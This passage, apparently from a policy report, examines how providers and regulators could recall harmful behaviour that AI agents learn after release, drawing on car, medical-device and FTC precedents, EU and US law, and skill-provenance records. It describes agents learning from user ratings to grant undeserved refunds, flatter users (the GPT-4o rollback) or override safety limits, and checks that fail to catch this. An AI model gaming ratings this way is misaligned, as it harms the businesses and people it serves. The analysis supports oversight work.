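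Waymo owns all the cars it recalled, so it reached every one without having to notify or persuade other owners. A provider has the same advantage with the skills it hosts. It could also reach the 10 self-hosted retailers in the invented case if their software still accepts updates from the provider, as Tesla's cars do from Tesla.

### When the update did not cure the fault

Four months after the Autopilot recall, NHTSA opened an investigation, called a recall query, into whether the remedy worked. It had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes several other doubts. One part of the remedy helped drivers notice when they had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering, but owners of cars already on the road had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again while driving. In a test with the cabin camera covered,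 the agency found no difference between old and updated cars in when the warnings began.

The 20 crashes alone don't prove that the update failed, because nearly two million cars had it and it may have prevented many other crashes. Judging the update would require comparing crashes per mile with and without it, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage figures to do this. The optional setting is a clearer weakness, because a car could count as remedied while its driver used the old setting.

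Waymo's school bus recall had a similar problem. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of its vehicles because most of the known violations had taken place after Waymo said it had fixed every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That comparison makes the remedy look worse than it was, since the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, while the period afterwards lasted almost a year. Waymo said it had received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), but a working remedy should have stopped the violations in November 2025.

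One of the later incidents had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car prompted a remote human assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Waymo had corrected the rule that made cars move out of a bus's way, but a person could still give the car permission to go.

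Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones followed the same pattern. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes under construction, partly because the software prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had new software.

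Eleven more incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 9 November. California then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the November recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

A car can enter a closed lane because it misses a sign, misreads the cones or gives too much weight to another danger. Fixing one cause leaves the others in place. The hypothetical refund agent might overpay because of the skill it learned, an old conversation in its memory or an approval from a careless employee, so the provider would have to keep checking refunds after deleting the skill.

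In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, vehicle safety researcher Koopman counts two failed fixes for the school bus problem and asks how anyone outside Waymo can trust the next one. Koopman also points out that the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused.

Waymo did accept such limits in its flood recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected deep water on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo barred its fleet from fast roads at times and places where flooding was likely. NHTSA accepted this as an interim remedy but told Waymo it still had to describe a final one. Agent providers could copy this two-stage approach by requiring a person to approve every refund from the day they discover the problem, and then taking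 the time to repair the skill properly.

### Medical devices that contain AI

In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues counted recalls of AI-enabled medical devices. Of 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, companies had recalled 60, or about 6%, a total of 182 times. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, followed by a loss or delay of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common for devices whose makers had reported no clinical testing.

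The study counted every recall of a device that contains AI, including recalls for hardware faults, so it can't show how often the AI was at fault. It also didn't measure whether the remedies worked. The early recalls suggest that some faults become visible only in ordinary use, and that better testing might have caught some of them. Almost all these devices have fixed models that change only when the maker updates them, even where the FDA has approved certain changes in advance.

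### A chatbot that learned to flatter

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and then returned to an earlier saved version, which engineers call a rollback. This is the closest precedent for the refund skill, because the model had learned from users' ratings to please users.

OpenAI released the update to users on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users soon complained, and by Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, and the process took about 24 hours.

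OpenAI explained the causes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. People often like agreement, and the company thought the ratings had weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check. Several changes that each looked useful may have done harm in combination.

The new version did well in the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to rely on the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release. The users in the trial could not have been much help, because the fault was telling them what they wanted to hear. A provider that looks only at customer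 ratings would have the same trouble noticing its refund skill.

The rollback removed the update, but the earlier version had faults too. *SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues, 2025), published two months before the update, found that GPT-4o often changed its answers when users disagreed. Restoring a model, like deleting a skill, also leaves in place anything the faulty version wrote to a user's saved memory or files.

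### Orders to delete whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models because of the data used to develop them. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC found that the company had misled people about this use of their photos and about deleting them. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete any model or algorithm it had developed even partly from customers' face data. In 2022 the FTC imposed a similar duty on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app had collected children's data without proper parental consent.

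The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid also dealt with harm from a system in use. The pharmacy chain's face recognition had wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement imposed a five-year ban on Rite Aid using the technology for security. The company also had to delete the images and any algorithms made from them, and tell third parties that had received either to do the same.

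These orders cover items derived from the unlawful data, whereas ordinary product recalls rarely have to deal with derived items. If a company trained three models on the data, it must delete all three, even if only one is still on sale. A company can't reliably comply without records of which data went into which model. The FTC also relies heavily on the company to confirm that it has deleted everything.

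Deletion is a blunt remedy because it destroys the whole model even when only part of the training data was unlawful. For the refund skill, it would mean deleting every skill the agent wrote while it could see the harmful one, including those that never mention refunds. This might be reasonable at 30 retailers, but deletion would be expensive if the provider had trained the habit into a model that all 400 use.

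### When each copy has learned something different

Waymo estimated in its school bus filing that 100% of the recalled units had the defect. It could make this estimate without inspecting any cars because they all ran the faulty software. For the same reason, engineers could find the cause once, test one correction and install it everywhere. Tesla and OpenAI had the same advantage.

In the invented case, a single correction will not fix every agent. It will work for the 90 retailers whose agents loaded the refund skill but did not build new skills from it. Agents at the other 30 have used it in new skills, which may differ from shop to shop. One might grant refunds for late parcels, while another might offer discounts to customers who threaten a bad review. The provider cannot assume that a correction tested at one shop will work at another.

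Finding the cause would also be harder. Waymo's fault arose from the combination of an old feature and a new way of predicting traffic, and every affected car had both. Agents that learn separately will each have a different mixture of skills. A skill that is harmless alone may cause trouble only at the few retailers whose agents have also learned a particular second skill, so investigators could no longer infer from a single complaint that every other agent has the same problem.

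Little precedent exists for recalling behaviour that a product learned from its users after release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a partial example. It went online in March 2016 and was meant to learn from conversations on Twitter. People quickly got it to post racist abuse, some of which it merely repeated on request, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. The company could switch it off because there was only one Tay and no business depended on it. Retailers that rely on an agent to answer their customers would find a shutdown much harder to accept.

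To check whether a recall had worked at the 30 retailers, the provider would have to give each agent a set of refund requests, including some it should refuse, and count how many agents decide correctly.

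## What does present law require when an AI system keeps learning?

EU law has rules for AI systems that keep learning after sale, but the most detailed ones cover only certain uses and do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The United States has comparable rules for medical devices, but no agency there has a general power to recall AI software. In the invented refund case, no rule in either place would clearly require the provider to recall the skill.

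The main EU law is the AI Act of 2024. The EU amended it in July 2026 and postponed many of its duties, partly because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

### Which agents are high-risk?

Most of the AI Act's duties on records, monitoring and correction cover only high-risk AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, gives two starting dates. From 2 December 2027 the duties cover systems intended for any use on a fixed list, which includes choosing job applicants, marking exams and assessing people's creditworthiness. From 2 August 2028 they also cover AI in products that need an outside safety check under other EU laws, such as lifts and many medical devices.

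The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. They usually count as AI systems and follow the same rules as other systems, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* A customer service agent that processes refunds becomes high-risk only if it also plays a part in decisions about credit or insurance, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). If it only processes refunds, the provider's main duty under the act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. The act does not require the provider to log or correct what the agent learns.

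Suppose the same provider sells a second agent, which decides which shoppers may pay in instalments. Because it assesses creditworthiness, it will be high-risk under the act. Like the first agent, it learns from customer ratings, and it comes to approve shoppers who threaten to leave a bad review.

Systems that reach the market before the starting date are exempt from these duties unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The act does not specify whether learning counts as a design change. If it doesn't, the provider could release the instalment agent in November 2027, let it learn for years and never have to comply.

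### Duties for high-risk systems

| Duty | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|
| Logs | The system records events automatically; providers and deployers each keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| Documentation | The provider keeps a technical description, including any planned changes, for ten years after release |
| Feedback loops | The provider designs a learning system so that biased outputs are as unlikely as possible to influence later inputs |
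| Monitoring | The provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |
| Correction | If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it immediately corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls it, and informs distributors and deployers |
| Incident reports | The provider reports a serious incident within 15 days, a death within 10, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two |

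The articles on monitoring and incident reports have formally applied since August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are not yet in force. The original act provided for a binding template for monitoring plans. Under the amended act, the Commission will instead issue guidance by 2 September 2027.

The instalment agent's habit is an example of a feedback loop, because its decisions affect its ratings, which affect its later decisions. The clause on feedback loops refers to "possibly biased outputs", so a provider might argue that it covers only discrimination. But favouring people who threaten bad reviews is a bias in the ordinary sense of the word, and an authority could reasonably insist that the clause covers it.

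If the logs are kept for only six months, the records of how the agent picked up its habit in January might be gone by the time a retailer notices the unpaid debts in September. The act requires logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, with six months as the minimum, so an authority could argue that a learning system's logs must be kept longer.

The act defines a recall as any measure to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers have it. Withdrawal has much the same meaning as for other products. Both definitions concern whole systems, so deleting one skill from agents that stay in use would be a corrective action rather than a recall or withdrawal. A corrective action has to bring the system back into line with the rules, so it would also have to cover skills derived from the deleted one.

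A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider would probably have to report it if the instalment agent learned to reject women more often than men with the same income, but probably not if the agent merely approved too many people.

After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Complying is harder when the agent learns, because it may keep rewriting its own skills during the investigation. The provider would probably need to stop the learning and save a copy of the agent's skills and memory before deleting anything.

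### Learning that the provider planned for

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose the assessment covered.

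Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes from continued learning are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the time of the first assessment, and included them in the technical documentation. Without this exception, an agent that learns every day might need a new assessment every day. The documentation must describe the changes in detail and explain how the system will stay compliant as it learns. The instructions for deployers must also list the planned changes.

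The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the act's explanatory text, makes the same exception for learning that consists of "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", but adds that the provider must also have had the changes assessed.

Suppose the provider of the instalment agent planned for it to learn better wording and a better order of questions, and tests every new skill for accurate lending decisions. The rules would then probably apply as follows:

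| What the agent learns | Did the provider plan for it? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| To ask about income before employment | Yes | No |
| To greet returning shoppers by name | No | No, because compliance and purpose stay the same |
| To approve shoppers who threaten a bad review | No | Yes, because its credit decisions become less accurate |
| To set prices for life insurance | No | Yes, because its purpose changes |

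Much depends on how precisely a provider must describe its plans. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg, points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider might write that its agent may learn anything that improves ratings, and then treat the bad-review habit as planned. Schnurr reads the Act as requiring even planned learning to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The requirement for a detailed description supports his reading, so such a vague plan should fail.

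For most uses on the list, including credit, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the plan may get no independent review until an authority asks to see it.

Planned changes to one AI system can also cause problems in others that rely on it. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one AI system rates each patient's surgical risk, and other systems use the rating to suggest anaesthetic doses and set ward alarms. A planned update improves the ratings for elderly patients, but the alarm system was tuned to the old ratings and may now work less well, even though nobody has changed it. A new skill in a shared library could affect other agents in the same way.

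Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification, but worries about the extra work. Schnurr also warns that a strict reading could discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to CERRE's series of papers, though Schnurr wrote this one independently. The concern about extra work is reasonable for updates made by hand, but weaker for an agent that changes itself many times a day, because nobody reviews each change anyway.

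Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the act's requirements. This seems right, because a provider can rely on the exception for planned learning only if it can show what the agent has learned and that the plan covered it. Article 43(4) doesn't mention a record of learned skills, but a provider would find it hard to use the exception without one.

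A deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider only has to help. If a shop hosts the instalment agent on its own servers and the agent learns something unplanned, it is unclear whether the shop has "made" the change. If it has, a small retailer could become responsible for assessing a skill it has never read.

The act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which Schnurr described in June 2026 as still to come. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage".

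### When an agent takes on a high-risk task unprompted

Suppose a company gives its staff a general office agent, and a manager asks it to summarise applications for a warehouse job. After a few such tasks and good feedback, the agent saves a skill for scoring applicants and drafting rejections for the lowest scorers. Choosing job applicants is a high-risk use, but nobody decided to use the agent for it.

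The AI Act classifies systems on the list by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. If a deployer changes that purpose and makes the system high-risk, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. In this example, neither company has deliberately changed anything. Schnurr writes that the rule is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. Article 43(4) doesn't help either, because a general office agent has never had a first assessment to compare the change against.

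The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would close part of this gap. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still listed them as a draft at the end of July. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a system's purpose will include high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding hiring in the terms of service, for example, is not enough if the provider's marketing suggests the system can be used for it.

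Under the draft, an agent advertised for "any office task" would therefore probably be high-risk from the start. The case is harder if the provider consistently excludes hiring but the agent learns to do it anyway. At first, perhaps nobody would have the duties of a high-risk provider. Once the employer notices the scores and keeps using them, it can hardly deny choosing this use.

### What authorities can order

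Since August 2026, national authorities have had the power to order recalls of AI systems, including those that are not high-risk. An authority can examine any AI system that it has reason to think endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply with the act, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can itself recall the system.

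This power is limited for ordinary agents. The order depends on a breach of the act, and few of the act's duties cover a customer service agent. The refund skill would not even qualify for an examination, because it costs retailers money but endangers nobody's health, safety or fundamental rights. Authorities can also require action when a high-risk system complies with the act but is still dangerous.

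If one company makes both an agent and the general-purpose model behind it, the Commission's AI Office usually has these powers instead of the national authorities. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can perform many kinds of task.

The Commission can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

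Recalling a model would make sense if training had put a dangerous behavior into its weights. If the behavior is in a skill file, the model may be sound, and recalling the model would disrupt every other product that uses it.

### Who pays for harm that a product learned to cause?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets injured people claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs on the provider's servers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity.

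The refund case falls outside this law too. The directive compensates people, not companies, for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A retailer that lost money on refunds would have to rely on its contract with the provider.

Suppose residents rate warm rooms highly, and the AI agent that controls their heating learns to override a temperature limit and causes a fire. A court would have to decide whether the agent offered the safety that people are entitled to expect. It must consider, among other things, the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

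Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. Without an exception, this defence would cover almost everything an agent learns. The new directive removes the defence for defects caused by software, software updates, missing safety updates or a substantial modification, if the cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates has that control. A provider would therefore remain responsible for agents it hosts, and probably for self-hosted agents that accept its updates.

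A provider's one other defence, available in most countries, is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is getting weaker for learned behaviour because experiments have shown that agents pick up bad habits from ratings. The relevant knowledge also includes what people found out while the product was still under the manufacturer's control.

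The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. An injured person who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

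If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect or its link to the damage is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A company has to disclose only the evidence it has. A provider that never recorded how its heating agent learned to ignore the limit may have little to hand over, and might benefit from keeping poor records. The directive limits this advantage. Its recitals give missing logging functions as an example of a breach that leads to a presumption of defect, if EU or national law requires the product to have them. The AI Act will require them for high-risk systems. For other agents, a court would have to rely on the rule for excessively difficult cases.

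The directive could eventually cover some agents that are already in use. If continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the recitals treat the modified version as new to the market from that moment. An agent sold in 2025 might therefore come under the directive in 2027 because of what it has learned, and the normal ten-year limit on liability would start again. Courts will have to decide how much learning counts as a substantial modification.

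### Product safety and cybersecurity

Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which also sets the consumer recall rules described earlier, companies and authorities judging whether a product is safe must consider its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" if the nature of the product requires it. This would cover the heating agent if a company sold it as part of a thermostat. Whether it covers an agent sold on its own is less certain, because the regulation defines a product as an "item" and does not mention software. The regulation concerns consumers' health and safety, so it would not cover the refund skill.

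The Machinery Regulation will apply from January 2027. Its list of safety components includes those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, as CERRE notes. A component that learns when to stop a saw, for instance, would be on the list.

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with security flaws in software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours, and they must inform affected users. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to correct, withdraw or recall products that do not meet the act's security requirements, and fix security flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

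These rules could cover a tool that an agent makes for itself if the tool has a security flaw, such as letting a crafted archive overwrite system files, but they would not cover a refund skill that has no security flaw, even if it caused large financial losses.

The Cyber Resilience Act could also cover the agents of only some of the 120 retailers in the refund case. It covers software that companies supply to customers, so it would probably cover the version that 10 retailers run on their own servers, and those agents are the hardest to reach. It does not generally cover services that run entirely on the provider's servers, so the 110 retailers that use the hosted version may have to rely on other security laws.

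Its definition of substantial modification closely resembles the one in the AI Act. Schnurr reports that, under draft Commission guidance, the test for a software update is whether it creates new risks, or increases old ones, that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. The same test could work well for learned skills. A reviewer could ask whether a skill lets the agent take actions that nobody considered when assessing the agent.

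### The United States

The closest US equivalent to Article 43(4) is the FDA's predetermined change control plan for medical devices. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans. Manufacturers normally need the FDA's permission before making changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With an approved plan, they can make the changes it describes without applying again.

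For devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the company intends to make. The second is a protocol for making and testing those changes. It covers the data, the retraining, the standard each new version must reach and how the company will release it. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

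Suppose a company makes software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from a new type of scanner, and to release the new version only if it finds at least as many strokes as the old one in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms. The plan doesn't cover detecting tumours, so the company must apply again if it wants to add that.

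The plan must also state whether updates are automatic and whether they will be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals. The second point would matter in the refund case, where one correction would not suit every retailer.

The FDA approach is stricter than the AI Act's in one important way, because the agency reviews the plan before the company can use it, while the provider reviews its own plan for most high-risk uses in the EU. The FDA approach is also much narrower. It suits software with one task and a clear measure of accuracy, and such a plan would be difficult to write for an agent that may learn almost anything.

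If a medical device proves dangerous, the FDA can order a recall. A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must normally report this to the FDA within ten working days. NHTSA has similar powers over software in cars. An AI customer service agent has no equivalent regulator, since the CPSC deals only with risks of injury.

The Federal Trade Commission comes closest to a general regulator because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, and financial harm is enough for it to act. If the provider had promised retailers that its agent would follow their refund policies, and kept making that promise after it knew about the skill, the FTC might treat this as deception.

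The FTC can require a company to delete models and algorithms, as it did with Everalbum. But it acts case by case, usually after harm has happened, and often through a settlement. It normally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. No general FTC rule requires a provider to record what its agents learn or to report a harmful skill.

State laws fill few of these gaps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires reports within 72 hours. Both laws deal with extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and neither creates a power to recall an AI system.

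Another California law, AB 316, matters more for learned behaviour. Since January 2026, it has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence in the state's courts that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A provider therefore could not defend itself by arguing that its agent taught itself the harmful skill, but it could still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the damage.

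Colorado's 2024 AI law came closest to the EU's approach. As first passed, it had an exception for continued learning much like Article 43(4). Changes did not count as a substantial modification if someone had determined them in advance, during the first impact assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation. But the law was about discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending, and the legislature postponed it before it took effect.

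### Other countries

Japan has let medical device makers get approval for planned changes since 2020. In 2023, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published shared principles for change control plans in devices that use machine learning. They recommended that companies limit these plans to specific changes and monitor devices after each change. The United Kingdom has no general AI law.

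South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to manage risks and keep records for "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care and lending. The government can order a company to stop or correct a violation.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are unusual because they mention retraining. If a provider that offers its system to the public discovers that the system has produced illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the system's behaviour through measures such as further training, and report the matter to the authorities. This duty applies to illegal content, so it would not clearly cover an agent that gives refunds it shouldn't.

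## What records would make a learned skill traceable?

To recall a learned skill, a provider must know what the agent learned it from, which deployers have it and what agents have since made from it. The provider must record this information as events happen. Ding and colleagues point out that if a system does not store an item's origin when it writes the item, auditors can later inspect only the item's current content and have to guess which record led to an action. Rollback also fails if the origin is missing.

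### Nine events in the life of a skill

Under the US food rule, a lot code stays with a food until a company transforms the food, and skills could follow the same principle. A copied skill would keep its identifier and version number, but an agent that rewrote or merged skills would create a new version and list the old ones as that version's parents. No regulator has adopted such a scheme for skills. The table shows one proposal, which combines the food rule's event records with data that research systems already collect.

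| Event | Data to record, with the time and exact version |
|---|---|
| Creation | Identifier; content hash; source experiences; model version; every skill and memory the agent could see |
| Check | Tests, results, and who or what ran them |
| Admission | Decision, reason and approver |
| Revision | Old and new hashes; the experiences behind the change |
| Merging or splitting | All parent and child versions |
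| Copying | Destination; hash of the copy on arrival |
| Loading | Deployer, agent and model version |
| Use | Task, action, the facts that justified it, any approval, result |
| Retirement | Reason, replacement, and which agents have confirmed removal |

The version number identifies the text an agent should have had, and the hash shows whether it had exactly that text. The model version matters because models differ greatly in how they respond to stored lessons, as Liang and colleagues found.

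The record needs to state which check a revised skill passed, because checks differ in strictness. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares five methods of improving skills. One of them, SkillOpt, saves a revision only if it scores strictly higher than the old skill on the same test cases. Another, Trace2Skill, saves any non-empty revision that differs from the current text. The record also needs to identify precisely who or what approved the change, because the approver may not be a person. *SkillWiki* (2026) presents a system in which agents by default propose, review and release changes on their own, although a user's decision takes priority.

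Records of use are the easiest to get wrong. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a log lacks a fact that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether an agent obeyed the rule, however many other events it contains. Suppose a retailer allows refunds only for parcels that arrive more than ten days late. If the log contains every refund but no delivery dates, an auditor cannot use it to tell the correct refunds from the wrong ones.

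Existing logs often have such gaps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replayed agents' logs through a rule-checking program. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action.

### The refund skill's record

In the invented refund case, the provider's record might look like this. The additional details are invented too.

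| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | returns-help, version 3 |
| Content hash | 9f2c… |
| Source experiences | 14 conversations at three retailers, all with top ratings |
| Model version | The provider's March release |
| Checks passed | Security scan; higher average rating in a trial |
| Approver | Automatic rule, no person |
| Parent | returns-help, version 2 |
| Child skills | Further skills at 30 retailers (27 hosted, 3 self-hosted) |
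| Recipients | 120 retailers (110 hosted, 10 self-hosted) |

Suppose a retailer notices refunds for parcels that arrived on time. Its use records show that the agent was using version 3 of the skill. The provider compares this with version 2 and finds a new instruction to offer a refund whenever a customer sounds unhappy. The creation record identifies the 14 conversations behind the change, in which the agent gave refunds that weren't owed and received top ratings.

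The check record shows why nobody stopped the skill. The trial measured customer ratings, which tend to rise when customers get undeserved refunds. The provider now knows it must change the trial as well as the skill, or the agent may learn the same habit again.

Next the provider traces forward, using the loading records to find the 120 retailers and the child entries to find the 30 of them that have further skills to examine. The provider should also check whether the agent learned anything else from the same 14 conversations. A second skill could have come from them without any link to the first, much as one lot of lettuce can go into several products.

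The links between skills form a lineage graph, in which an arrow runs from each version to any version an agent made from it. If a skill is harmful, the provider has to examine it and every version derived from it, directly or indirectly, and contact every deployer that has loaded any of them. In the refund case, those deployers are the same 120 retailers. If one of the 30 had published its new skill in the shared library, the provider might have had to contact deployers beyond the 120.

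It is harder to decide what counts as a link between two skills. When an agent edits an old skill, the link is obvious. But an agent may also write a new skill while the refund skill is in view, and make the new one similarly generous without copying any text. The creation record therefore lists everything the agent could see when it wrote the skill. The provider could treat direct edits as certain links and everything else in view as possible ones. If it disabled every skill with a possible link, it might lose a harmless gift-wrapping skill written in the same session. Testing those skills first would take longer but disable fewer harmless ones.

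Liu and colleagues' SkillVine uses a graph in which each point is a version of the entire library. This is convenient for restoring a library, but a provider tracing the descendants of one skill needs a separate point for each skill.

### How far do existing systems go?

Microsoft already has a tool, Skill Optimization, that writes skills for agents from records of their work and traces lessons to their sources. Microsoft described it in November 2026. *Learning agent skills from production traces*, by Komma, Kim and colleagues, starts with a real retail agent that promised a customer a full refund of $33 for a cancelled order. Its instructions were to charge a $5 fee after two hours, so the refund should have been $28. Nobody had logged an error. The only evidence was the trace, a record of the request, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and its answer.

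Skill Optimization samples recent traces and labels each one acceptable or in need of improvement. A language model compares traces with opposite outcomes and writes lessons from them. Each lesson must quote its trace, and the software discards any quotation it cannot find in the trace, along with any lesson that has no quotations left. A planner then chooses the smallest change to the agent's skills that would fix the pattern and gives a reason.

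Each new skill goes through quality checks and a security scan. If the developer has set up an evaluation, the system compares the agent with and without the skill on traces that were not used to create it. The system saves each accepted skill as a version that nobody can edit. A developer then decides whether to attach it to an agent and can return to the previous version.

On Microsoft's internal benchmarks, agents with the learned skills scored an average of 9.2 points higher, and the largest gain was 19.9 points. Komma and colleagues measured how useful the skills were, but they report no measure of how well people can trace a faulty one. Quotations make invented lessons less likely, but an agent could still draw the wrong lesson from a genuine quotation, such as a customer's thanks for an undeserved refund. The developer who approves the skill could catch the mistake if they know the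 refund policy.

The tool is part of Microsoft's Foundry platform. Foundry's optimizer, which proposes changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model, was still in preview in November, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026).

Saving fixed versions of skills is becoming normal. Microsoft's documentation describes a central store where every update to a skill creates a new version that nobody can change. OpenAI's *Versions*, a developer reference page, describes the same arrangement and lists an identifier, creation time, name and description for each version. Anthropic's *Versions* lists similar fields. These records let a deployer establish which version it had. A provider needs further records to find the conversations a skill was learned from or everyone who loaded it.

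Some research systems keep such records, mainly to improve skills. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats each skill as a contract with a version number, which describes what the skill is for, when it applies, how to carry it out, and what an observer should see if an agent follows it. After each task, the system compares the agent's behaviour with the contract. The contract may be too loose if the agent met its conditions and still failed, or too strict if the agent broke it and succeeded.

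Skill-V then drafts a revision and tests it on stored evidence from earlier tasks. It accepts the revision only if the contract predicts success and failure at least as well as before. In a simulated household, agents completed 95.3% of their tasks with this safeguard and 75.0% without it. Without the safeguard, the system accepted 46 revisions instead of 10, and only 27 of the 46 would have met all the conditions. In a simulated web shop, the full system succeeded 85.9% of the time.

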